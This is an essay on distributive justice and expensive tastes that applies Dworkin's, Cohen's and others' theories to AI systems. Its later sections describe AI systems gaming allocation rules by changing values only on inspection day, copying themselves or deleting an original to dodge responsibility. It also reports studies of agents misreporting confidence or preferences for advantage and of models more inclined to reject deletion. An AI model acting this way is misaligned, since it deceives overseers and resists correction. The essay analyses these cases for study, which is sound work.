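| Her present preferences | 40 | 120 | 40 | 60 |
| Her present preferences, minus changes she is responsible for | 40 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| No preferences, only equal shares | 60 | 60 | 60 | 30 |

The third row assumes Irene is responsible for half of the change. If she has 40 units, her love of opera lowers her welfare from 60 to 20, so she should bear half of that loss. Her share would fall to 40 units if she were fully responsible and rise to 120 if she were not responsible at all. An essay in Boston Review defends intermediate positions of this kind, arguing that what people could have avoided may affect their entitlements without settling them.

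### The preferences people start with

If Irene's claim depends on the tastes she had at 20, neither she nor anyone else can increase it by changing her tastes later. Arneson's theory gives similar protection, because it compares people's decision trees once, at the start of adulthood. But the trees include lives in which people's preferences change, so someone still has to decide whether to value Irene's years as an opera lover by her preferences at 20 or at 40.

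In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve shows how differently a person's original and acquired preferences can value the same life. His scale runs from 0, the worst possible life by a person's own standards, to 1, the best. A struggling artist rates his present life at 0.8 and the life of a rich banker with a banker's values at 0.3. If friends and the passage of time turned him into that banker, he would rate the banker's life at 1. Judged by his original preferences, he would be badly off in a life he considered ideal, and turning him back into an artist would count as benefiting him.

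This difficulty arises only when people change their minds about which preferences are good to have. Voorhoeve contrasts the artist with a hedonist who used to prefer fish and now prefers steak. The hedonist has always ranked dinners by the pleasure they give her, including the pleasure she would get if her tastes were different, so her past and present selves agree about how well off she is. If welfare is just enjoyment, Irene's changes of mind about the value of opera do not affect her welfare at any age.

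Early preferences are also no better a basis for a claim than later ones. Irene's modest tastes came from her parents, her school and what her town offered. If she had grown up in an opera-loving home, her original preferences would have entitled her to 120 units a year for life. Her later love of opera may owe more to her own thinking than anything she liked at 20 did.

Fixing people's shares also does not fully protect them against manipulation, because a manipulator may still change what they do with those shares. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) describes a planner who uses people's preferences to work out prices and transfers, makes the transfers and then lets everyone trade. If someone manipulates a person's preferences after the transfers but before the trading, her budget may stay the same, but the planner can no longer show that the intended bundle is the best one she can afford.

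### Present preferences

Consulting Irene's present preferences respects her as she is when she makes the claim. In *Miswanting*, Sunstein (2026) gives a similar reason for valuing goods by what people will pay for them. He considers this a reasonable measure in general and a way of respecting people's autonomy.

New preferences may also be better ones. In *Happiness, Higher Wants, and Policy Evaluation*, the economist Niclas Berggren (2026) models people who learn to want more demanding things. He concludes that as their standards rise, they judge their lives more critically and may report less satisfaction, although their lives are better by a broader standard. This gives others a reason to respect Irene's love of opera, but it weakens her request for money. If opera has improved her life, her lower satisfaction does not show that she is worse off than her neighbours. She could reply that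 loving opera improves a person's life only if they get to hear it.

Voorhoeve objects that using present preferences neglects people's interest in keeping the values they have. When the artist becomes a banker, his rating of his own life rises from 0.8 to 1, so by this measure his welfare has improved. An official using the measure would have to regard a place at business school as worth more to the artist than help with his art, even while the artist was turning the place down. People devoted to a friend or a cause usually want to stay devoted, but the measure gives weight to that wish only if staying devoted also makes their preferences easier to satisfy.

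It can also be hard to tell whether people have learned something or merely got used to it. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) examines this problem for large public policies, which can change the preferences people use to judge them. Many Ljubljana residents protested when plans for a car-free city centre were announced, but approval was high once the plans were carried out. Residents may have discovered that the shops survived, or they may like whatever arrangement is in place. Only the first explanation gives their later opinion more authority than their earlier one.

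### Tastes lowered by deprivation

Basing claims on present preferences can also entitle people to too little. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed preferences that shrink to fit what is available. The title comes from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Amartya Sen made the related point that people in lasting poverty may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and want little else.

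Suppose Lena grew up in such poverty and gets 3 units of welfare from each unit of resources. She needs only 20 units of resources a year to reach a welfare of 60. If her share depends on her present preferences, she gets a third of what other people get, and having adapted to poverty becomes a reason to keep her poor. Using her original preferences would give her the same share, because she has been poor all her life. So would subtracting the changes she is responsible for, since she is responsible for none of them. Of the four views in the table, only equal shares would give her 60 units of resources.

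It is harder to say what is wrong with Lena's preferences. Adaptation cannot be the whole problem, since Rawls expected reasonable citizens to fit their tastes to their income. Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, holds that something else always explains why an adaptive preference is troubling. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) replies with an account on which only some adaptive preferences are irrational. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from the standpoint of one time in her life but unobjectionable from another.

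Lena's claim may not depend on settling this dispute. Begon (2015) argues in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* that a preference can be an unreliable guide to what a person is entitled to without being irrational. Begon applies this to disabled people, arguing that a theory of justice may sometimes set aside their preferences without disrespecting them or their culture. Likewise, Lena's contentment may be sensible and good for her but still a poor measure of what others owe her.

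The most natural explanation is that Lena adapted to less than her fair share, whereas Rawls's citizens adapt to a fair one. But this explanation relies on a standard of fair shares that does not come from Lena's preferences. In *Why Preference Satisfaction Cannot Ground an Egalitarian Theory of Justice*, Schaller concludes that neither actual nor idealized preferences should determine people's shares. He cites sour grapes, insatiable preferences and the endowment effect (people's tendency to value things more once they own them). A welfare egalitarian could instead ask what Lena would have wanted had she grown up with equal opportunities. Nobody can answer that with much confidence, because such an upbringing might have made her a very different person.

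### Endorsement and the conditions of change

Historical views consider how a person acquired a preference as well as what it is. As Knight reads Cohen's later view, people have an excuse for the cost of a taste only if they endorsed it before acquiring it. Irene would have one if she took up opera because she already believed at 29 that it was a great art, but not if she went to please her employer and came to value it later. Endorsing a taste afterwards affects only whether others can expect the person to get rid of it.

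The distinction is clearer when someone regrets her taste. Suppose that at 50 Irene stopped valuing opera but still could not enjoy anything cheaper. If she had endorsed opera beforehand, she would keep her excuse for acquiring the taste but lose her reason for refusing a cure. Others could fairly offer her one and stop paying if she turned it down, provided that it took none of her time or money and caused her no trouble.

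Endorsement cannot be the only test, because Lena may have endorsed her modest wants all her life. The conditions in which people form their preferences also seem to matter. Voorhoeve allows that coercion, oppression, interference with a person's thinking or a very limited environment might discredit the resulting preferences. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) similarly distinguishes satisfying a preference induced by someone else from flourishing through an informed commitment that the person endorses on reflection and remains free to revise. Its examples include platforms that learn which emotional states keep users engaged. A friend who lends Irene recordings leaves her free to revise her tastes, whereas a company that exploits her loneliness to sell subscriptions may not.

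However, a person with a discredited preference can still have a claim. If the company left Irene with a craving she could not get rid of, the craving would be a poor guide to what is good for her, but it would also be a misfortune she was not responsible for. She might have a strong claim to help, perhaps in losing the taste rather than satisfying it.

A related worry concerns authenticity, or living by one's own values. Bou-Habib and Olsaretti (2016), in *Equality of resources and the demands of authenticity*, find a tension in Dworkin's later work between valuing authentic lives and holding people responsible for what their ambitions cost others. They think his ways of removing the tension fail, and that reconciling the two ideas requires revising equality of resources. Having to pay the full price of opera pressures Irene to give up something she believes in, while people with inexpensive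 convictions face no such pressure.

Dworkin can reply with his account of what makes a life good. As Clayton explains, Dworkin thought living well means responding well to the right challenge, and that a person with an unjustly large share of resources faces the wrong one. On this view, Irene lives authentically by doing what she can for opera on a fair share, and extra money would not make her life better. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that equal resources are fair shares, which Irene disputes.

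### A fresh start at 50

At 50 Irene has her old tastes back, but her savings are gone. Fleurbaey defends giving people in her position a fresh start. *Fresh starts*, a chapter of his 2008 book, distinguishes between regret caused by learning and regret caused by a genuine change of preferences. Irene made a mistake at 30 if she has since discovered that she never much enjoyed opera, but not if she truly loved it and now values other things. Fleurbaey regards being able to change one's mind as an important freedom, and people have less of it if they must live for decades with the results of choices they would no longer make.

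The difficulty is that a fresh start can take resources from people who did not change. Suppose Irene and Sam each have 120 units to spend over their lives. Before turning 50, Sam spends 60 and Irene spends 90, leaving him 60 and her 30. A complete fresh start at 50 would pool the remaining 90 units and give them 45 each. Sam would lose 15 units, and his lifetime total would be 105 to Irene's 135. He could fairly complain that he is now paying for her past evenings at the opera.

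Fleurbaey challenges the intuition that it is unfair to tax people who stayed frugal in order to help spendthrifts who regret their spending. One argument for his view is that Irene, the regretful spendthrift, now has the same preferences as frugal Sam and is worse off than him by those preferences. Sam might also have changed his mind, in which case the policy would have helped him. The strength of Sam's complaint depends partly on what welfare means. If it means enjoyment, the evenings Irene spent her money on still count, because her later regret cannot undo her enjoyment of them, but they count for little if it means satisfying the preferences she has now.

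A fresh start also gives people a reason to overspend. If Irene and Sam expect to pool what is left, each unit one of them spends early reduces their own later share by only half a unit. Anyone can also pretend to feel regret. Fleurbaey argues that a forgiving policy would still differ significantly from an unforgiving one even if people misreported their preferences, but he concludes that the best policy would also restrict early decisions, for example through compulsory saving. If everyone had to keep at least 50 units until the age of 50, Irene could spend only 70 before then. Pooling would then give her and Sam 55 each, so Sam would lose 5 units instead of 15, but Irene would have less to spend on opera while she loved it.

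### Whole lives and single moments

Sam's complaint is about whole lives, while Irene's request is about how she and Sam compare from 50 onwards. This difference matters in the original example, where an equal share of 60 units a year gives Irene a welfare of 90 for ten years, 30 for the next twenty and 90 for the last thirty. Her lifetime average is 70, compared with 60 for everyone else. An egalitarian who compares whole lives would say she has no claim at 40, even though she then has half the welfare of the people around her.

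Whole-life equality also requires predictions. Irene's welfare has averaged 60 by age 40 and 50 by age 50. If she then gives up opera, she will end up ahead of other people, but if she loves it until she dies, her lifetime average will be 40. An official deciding at 50 whether she needs help would have to guess which will happen or wait until it was too late to help her.

Restoring equality at every moment avoids these guesses and helps people while they need help. But nobody would have a reason to save, since savers would always have to share their money with those who had spent theirs. Fleurbaey's fresh start is more limited because it helps people only after they have changed their minds.

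All these averages assume that years in which Irene cared about different things can be added up. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) treats a person's selves at different times rather like different people, whose preferences need to be combined when they conflict. Voorhoeve considers weighting each set of preferences by how long the person holds it. Someone who had an artist's values for 30 years and then a banker's for 10 would supposedly benefit from evening classes in art appreciation, even if he saw no point in them, because his abandoned values would outweigh his current ones.

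### What officials would need to know

To base Irene's share on her original preferences, officials would need reliable evidence of what she was like at 20, perhaps decades later. To base it on her present preferences, they would need to know only what she wants now, but they would have to detect lies and recognize cases like Lena's. Subtracting the changes she is responsible for requires the most evidence, including evidence of whether she valued opera before she took it up, what she knew about the cost and who influenced her.

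Some of this evidence may not exist. According to research reviewed in *Constructive Alignment* (2026), making a choice can change people's preferences, mostly when those preferences were weak or uncertain. If Irene had no firm opinion of opera at 29, going to a performance may have helped form the opinion whose origin officials must date under Knight's distinction. The same review reports that people tend to become more self-controlled and more concerned with the long term as they age. This makes regret about early spending fairly predictable, which strengthens the case for compulsory saving but weakens the excuse that nobody could have foreseen the regret.

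Collecting the evidence would also be intrusive. Cohen imagined an official from the Ministry of Equality asking, "Are you, by any chance, unusually happy today?" He accepted that this intrusion might be a reason not to pursue equality of welfare fully, but denied that it showed that welfare was the wrong thing to equalize.

Equal shares require no evidence about tastes. Voorhoeve suggests a less austere alternative, a public list of goods that people with different values can recognize as important, such as health, leisure, wealth, time with family and friends, and success in their main endeavours. The list would also include the conditions people need to keep or develop the values they want to have. Lena would have a claim to an ordinary share even if she had learned to want very little, and Irene would have a claim to the chance to discover opera and to give it up. But each good would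 have the same weight for everyone, so Irene could not claim 120 units a year at 40 merely because she valued opera more than leisure or wealth. Voorhoeve admits that a list cannot fully respect each person's view of their own good, but answers that no measure based on preferences can either once people change their minds about what to value.

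## AI systems that change their own values or have them designed

People can save, copy and edit software, so an earlier version of an AI system might still be available to ask what it thinks of the system's later values. Once Irene is 40, nobody can ask her 20-year-old self what she thinks of her tastes. Changing an AI system's values might also take hours instead of decades.

The cases below assume either that some AI systems could have claims of their own or that they could hold resources for the values they serve. The first assumption is disputed. In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025). The median respondent put the chance that such systems are possible in principle at 90 per cent, and the chance that one would exist by 2030 at 20 per cent, though the sample probably overrepresents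 people who take the idea seriously. The technology executive Suleyman insists that AI systems have no feelings or innate preferences, and that developers must keep it that way (*A warning about 'model welfare'*, 2026). The blog post *Why digital minds could be a big deal* argues that people owe a system some consideration whenever the evidence doesn't settle whether it has moral standing.

An AI system could hold resources without having any welfare, for example by bidding for computing time or running a charity's budget. If its values became costly to serve, the loss would fall on its owner or the charity's beneficiaries, and any claim to more resources would be theirs. Cases are harder when the system has claims of its own.

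### Minds that are very easy or very hard to satisfy

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) calls a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, which makes it the opposite of Louis. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, one way to make a super-beneficiary is to give a mind preferences that take almost no resources to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist or that someone press a particular red button once. Some philosophers would not count such odd preferences towards anyone's welfare. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a designer could instead give the mind ordinary preferences for love, knowledge and achievement, which virtual reality could satisfy with few resources, and make the mind endorse them.

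In a world with many such minds, humans would have the expensive tastes, because they need food and housing while a digital mind needs only hardware and electricity. Shulman and Bostrom worry that an equal basic income, shared with a fast-growing population of digital minds, would fall below what a human needs to survive. The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that many states already pay disabled people extra, and few people call this unfair. Governments could pay humans more for the same reason, that they need more. Cohen would agree, since nobody chose to need food. But the same argument would apply to any digital mind that was harder to satisfy than a human through no choice of its own.

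Shulman and Bostrom find it harder to say what it would mean for a mind to have superhumanly strong preferences. The standard theory assigns numbers to a person's preferences based on their choices between gambles. Multiplying all the numbers by ten would not change any choice, so choices alone cannot show that one mind wants something more than another does.

Under equality of welfare, an AI system's share of resources depends heavily on how much welfare officials think it gets from each unit. Suppose a human and an AI system share 120 units of resources, and the human gets 1 unit of welfare from each. If officials estimate that the system also gets 1, it receives 60 units of resources. If they estimate 10, it receives about 11, and if they estimate one tenth, it receives about 109, though its choices are consistent with all three estimates.

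One solution is to adjust everyone's scale so that each mind has an equal say. Shulman and Bostrom object that a digital thermostat might then count as much as a complex mind, and that the method leaves out the emotional signs people use to judge how much someone wants something. Weighting minds by their bargaining power would avoid this, but comes "perilously close" to the view that might makes right. They do not settle the matter, and the forum post contains the fair criticism that they give little argument that digital minds would have stronger preferences than humans.

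### What each rule rewards

Now suppose the system can choose how much welfare it gets from each unit. The table shows its share of the 120 units under three rules.

| System's welfare per unit | Equal welfare | Greatest total welfare | Equal resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 0 | 60 |
| 1 | 60 | Any share | 60 |
| 2 | 40 | 120 | 60 |

Equality of welfare gives the system more resources if it becomes harder to satisfy. As with Ann, its welfare is still lower, 40 instead of 60, so it benefits from the change only if it can use the extra units for its old aims. This was contrived in Ann's case but may be routine for software. The system could save a copy of itself, adopt values that are harder to satisfy, collect its 80 units and restore the copy. If officials responded by checking its values every month, it would need the new values only on the day of the check.

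A rule that maximizes total welfare rewards a system for becoming more efficient, and the system does not need to change back afterwards. If it doubles the welfare it gets from each unit, it receives all 120 units and has a welfare of 240, while the human gets nothing. (If welfare rose with the square root of resources, the system would get 96 units.) Shulman and Bostrom accept that simple utilitarianism, if everyone complied with it, would require humans to give everything to super-beneficiaries and to perish once humans were no longer useful. But being easy to satisfy does not by itself earn a mind a larger share. A mind that wants only for a red button to be pressed gains no welfare from further resources once someone has pressed it. A utilitarian would give this mind nothing more and might use the resources to create others like it.

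Dividing resources equally removes an AI system's reason to change its values but leaves it a reason to copy itself. If the system makes nine copies and each counts as a person, 120 units are divided among eleven claimants. Each gets about 11 units, so the system and its copies together hold about 109. Dworkin's auction avoids this only because the number of islanders is fixed.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which humans get 0.01 per cent of all resources and super-beneficiaries get the rest. They think this could be at least 90 per cent as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds would make the economy much richer. A fixed division between the two groups would also stop digital minds from taking resources from humans by changing their values or multiplying. The digital minds would still have to divide their own share, and they would have the same incentives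 to change their values or multiply to gain resources from one another.

### Who chose, who benefits and who should pay

Three cases differ in who chose an AI system's expensive tastes. In the first, a system rewrites its own values, knowing that the new ones will take more resources to satisfy. In the second, a system builds a successor whose values take more resources to satisfy than its own. In the third, a developer trains such values into a system. Suppose that in each case the system with the expensive tastes has 60 units of resources and a welfare of 30, while everyone else has 60 units and a welfare of 60. The table shows whether that system has a claim to more resources.

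| System with the costly values | Dworkin | Cohen in 1989 | Cohen in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrote its own values | Only if it disowns them | No | Yes, if it already valued the new aims |
| Successor built by another system | Only if it disowns them | Yes, unless it could easily change them | Yes, if they rest on its own judgment of value |
| System trained by a developer | Only if it disowns them | Yes, unless it could easily change them | Yes, if they rest on its own judgment of value |

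An AI system that rewrites its own values is in much the same position as Louis, who deliberately cultivated his expensive tastes. A successor system, or one that got its values from training, is more like someone who grew up eating plovers' eggs, except that somebody may have designed its values for gain.

The difference between Cohen's 1989 and 2004 positions matters more for software than for people, because few people can get rid of a taste at will, while retraining a system might be cheap. In that case, on the 1989 view, the system could claim only the cost of retraining, and nothing if it refused to be retrained. On the 2004 view, a successor that judged an expensive science worth pursuing could remain devoted to it and still claim compensation.

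The last two rows of the table are identical because the tests apply only to the system that has the values, not to who gave it those values or why. But a builder can gain, without changing its own values, by giving a successor values that take more resources to satisfy. Suppose a human and a system have 60 units of resources each under equality of welfare, and the system builds a successor that shares its aims. If all three get 1 unit of welfare from each unit of resources, they have 40 units each, and the builder and successor together hold 80. If the successor gets only half a unit of welfare from each, it receives 60 units and the others receive 30 each, so the builder and successor together hold 90. A loyal successor can spend the extra 10 units on the aims they share.

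A developer can also profit from giving a system expensive tastes. Suppose a company trains a companion system to want large amounts of computing time, which the company sells. If the public paid to make up the system's shortfall in welfare, the money would go to the company.

Refusing to pay would stop this, but it would leave the companion with a welfare of 30 because of a decision someone made before it existed. Charging the maker seems fairer. Shulman and Bostrom imagine humans who could produce a baby every few minutes from garden debris, and suggest that society might require prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs. They were concerned about the number of offspring, but a bond could also cover costly tastes. In the example, the companion needs 120 units a year to reach a welfare of 60, and an ordinary share provides only 60. If invested funds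 earn 5 per cent a year and the companion might run indefinitely, the maker would have to deposit 1,200 units to cover the annual shortfall. A maker who chose ordinary values would not have to deposit anything for this purpose.

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that anyone who duplicates themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. This works well for votes, where the aim is to protect everyone else, but less well for resources. If a builder had to split its 60 units with its successor, outsiders would lose nothing, but the successor would have 30 units and, with its costly values, a welfare of only 15. A bond protects both outsiders and the successor if the maker can afford it and officials can estimate the cost in advance.

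Payment in advance is important because there may be nobody to charge later. A builder could, for example, delete itself after finishing its successor. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that threats of personal punishment may not deter minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a collective goal, and suggest aiming sanctions at their creators or at the goal itself. If the builder still exists but posted no bond, society could support the successor first and recover the money from the builder afterwards, as governments sometimes do with parents who fail to support a child.

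### Origin and moral status

Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if they came into existence in different ways. This principle of ontogeny non-discrimination seems to rule out treating minds differently because of their origins.

The principle concerns moral status, and beings of equal status can have claims of different sizes. Louis has the same status as someone who has the same taste but did not choose it, yet Cohen in 1989 would have given Louis less help. Bostrom and Shulman say that equal status does not require equal treatment in every respect. They suggest, for example, that society might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to discourage people from making them.

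A principle that reduces a claim because of the claimant's own choices treats digital minds just as Cohen treated people. Reducing a claim because of the maker's choices is harder to defend, since the authors say such principles are mainly meant to prevent digital minds from becoming an abused subordinate caste. Their test is whether people would accept the same rule for non-digital minds. If two parents raised a child on plovers' eggs in the hope of a larger state benefit, most people would probably be willing to charge the parents, but not to give the child less than another child who acquired the same taste by accident. Limiting the child's future vote would seem even worse.

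Under Cohen's 1989 test, an AI system might escape responsibility for costly values by copying itself. Suppose it deliberately adopts such values, makes an exact copy of itself and deletes the original. The copy remembers making the choice, but if it is a new individual, it never made one. The copy would then be entitled to compensation and the original would not, although the two are functionally identical. To prevent this, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances of an AI system could share responsibility, just as people hold a person responsible for what they did years ago. This seems fair for an exact copy, but not for a successor with different values and no part in the decision.

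### Endorsement by design

Dworkin's test and Cohen's later one both depend on whether someone identifies with a taste. A developer that can train a system to have a taste may also be able to train it to identify with that taste or not. Identifying with a taste counts against a claim to compensation on Dworkin's test and in favour of one on Cohen's, so a developer that knew which test a government applied could decide in advance whether its system would have a claim.

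Parents and schools shape people's convictions too, and Dworkin still took adults' endorsements seriously. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences with digital minds. There may be no natural default for a programmer to leave in place, so the programmer has to choose some set of preferences. A designer might also be able to make a digital mind more unified than an engineered child, who might have deeper inclinations that conflict with the engineered ones.

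They mention this unity as a possible advantage because it would spare the mind inner conflict, but it also makes endorsement less informative. When a person claims to love a taste but keeps struggling against it, others have some reason to doubt the claim. A perfectly unified system would provide no such evidence, no matter who designed it or why.

Bostrom and Shulman accept that designers may give AI systems particular motivations and should make them likely to approve of having been created. But they oppose creating any mind that will probably lead a wretched life, whether or not it would welcome its existence. Judging whether a life is wretched requires some measure of how the mind is faring besides its own approval. Their position also supports giving that approval less weight when whoever designed the mind to approve stands to gain from it, such as a company that would otherwise have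 to pay.

They also suggest letting earlier saved versions of a digital mind veto later changes after observing their effects. This would help with a system that rewrites itself, because an official could ask the saved version whether it valued the new aims before the system adopted them. Knight thinks Cohen must ask this question, and nobody could reliably answer it about Irene. But a veto would also give the original values authority over the acquired ones, which is hard to justify if the system has learned something. The procedure is less useful for a system whose developer gave it its values, because the developer shaped the earlier versions too.

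### What researchers have observed

These cases are thought experiments. Research on current AI systems is mostly about language models, and it measures their choices and the text they write, not their welfare.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose between tasks and then start the one they chose. The models tended to avoid tedious work and questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger preferences and were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives do not easily explain many of these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks. If they are right, a developer may give a system a costly preference without choosing or foreseeing it. A bond could still cover the cost, but the developer would have been at most careless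 rather than cynical.

Other results suggest that the preferences are less stable. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, found reliable correlations between what models said they preferred and what they did, but these were stronger in some models than in others, and perturbations changed the models' responses. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between outcomes while performing different tasks, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The broad ordering of outcomes stayed the same across tasks, but the rates at which the models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47.

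Equality of welfare depends on rates as well as orderings. Trhlik and colleagues measured rates between outcomes within one model, not welfare between minds, but a similar instability in comparisons between minds would have large effects. If a change of task alone lowered the system's measured rate from 1 to 1/2.47, its share of the 120 units would rise from 60 to about 85.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to rewrite their system prompts, the standing instructions that guide a model's answers. Across 54 runs, the models kept returning to honesty, clarity and curiosity, even in a run with more than 100 revisions. When told to make themselves happier, GPT-4o and Grok-4 wrote mostly about contentment and playfulness and listed almost nothing to avoid. If these prompts expressed real preferences, those preferences would take few resources to satisfy. But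 Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not whether the models' values had changed.

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave coding agents short statements of values. Agents told to value openness to change generally performed better than agents told to value conservation. When agents were allowed to revise their statements, those that started with the best-performing values did worse and those that started with the worst-performing values did better, which narrowed the differences. Neither experiment offered a model more resources for becoming harder to satisfy.

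There is better evidence that training can shape what a model identifies with. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on purely descriptive statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's parameters or its goal. Models trained to identify with their parameters became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete them. When asked how to configure a successor, the original models chose to make it a continuation of themselves in 4 per cent of answers, while models trained to identify with their goal did so in 44 per cent. All of these questions were hypothetical and multiple-choice. Anthropic says the constitution it wrote for its Claude models plays a crucial role in their training. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi reports that this model's endorsement of the constitution is similar to that of other recent Claude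 models. The endorsement may be sincere, but it is weak evidence that the model would have found these values appealing without the training.

There appears to be no published case of an AI system changing its values to get a larger share of anything. Researchers have seen systems misreport, which is easier. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language model agents how confident they were in their answers, then asked again after telling them that selection depended on reported confidence. Compared with a neutral second request, reported confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes agents that got partners they preferred by misstating their preferences under the Boston mechanism, which favours applicants who rank an option first.

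An AI system could also benefit from exaggerating its needs. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) reports experiments in which Claude Opus 4.8 showed more regard for another model's welfare when that model expressed more distress. The experiments did not show that the other models expressed distress in order to get help, but a system that learned from such exchanges could discover that doing so works.

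Zhou and colleagues greatly reduced the exaggeration by cancelling the benefit of being selected and rewarding agents for accuracy. When agents had a tool that showed their expected payoffs, the average gap between reported and original confidence was 0.325 under a scheme that rewarded accuracy but left the benefit of selection in place, and 0.014 or less when that benefit was also cancelled. The method relies on spot checks of whether an answer was correct. Officials dividing resources by welfare would have no comparable way to check how much welfare a system gets from each unit of resources.
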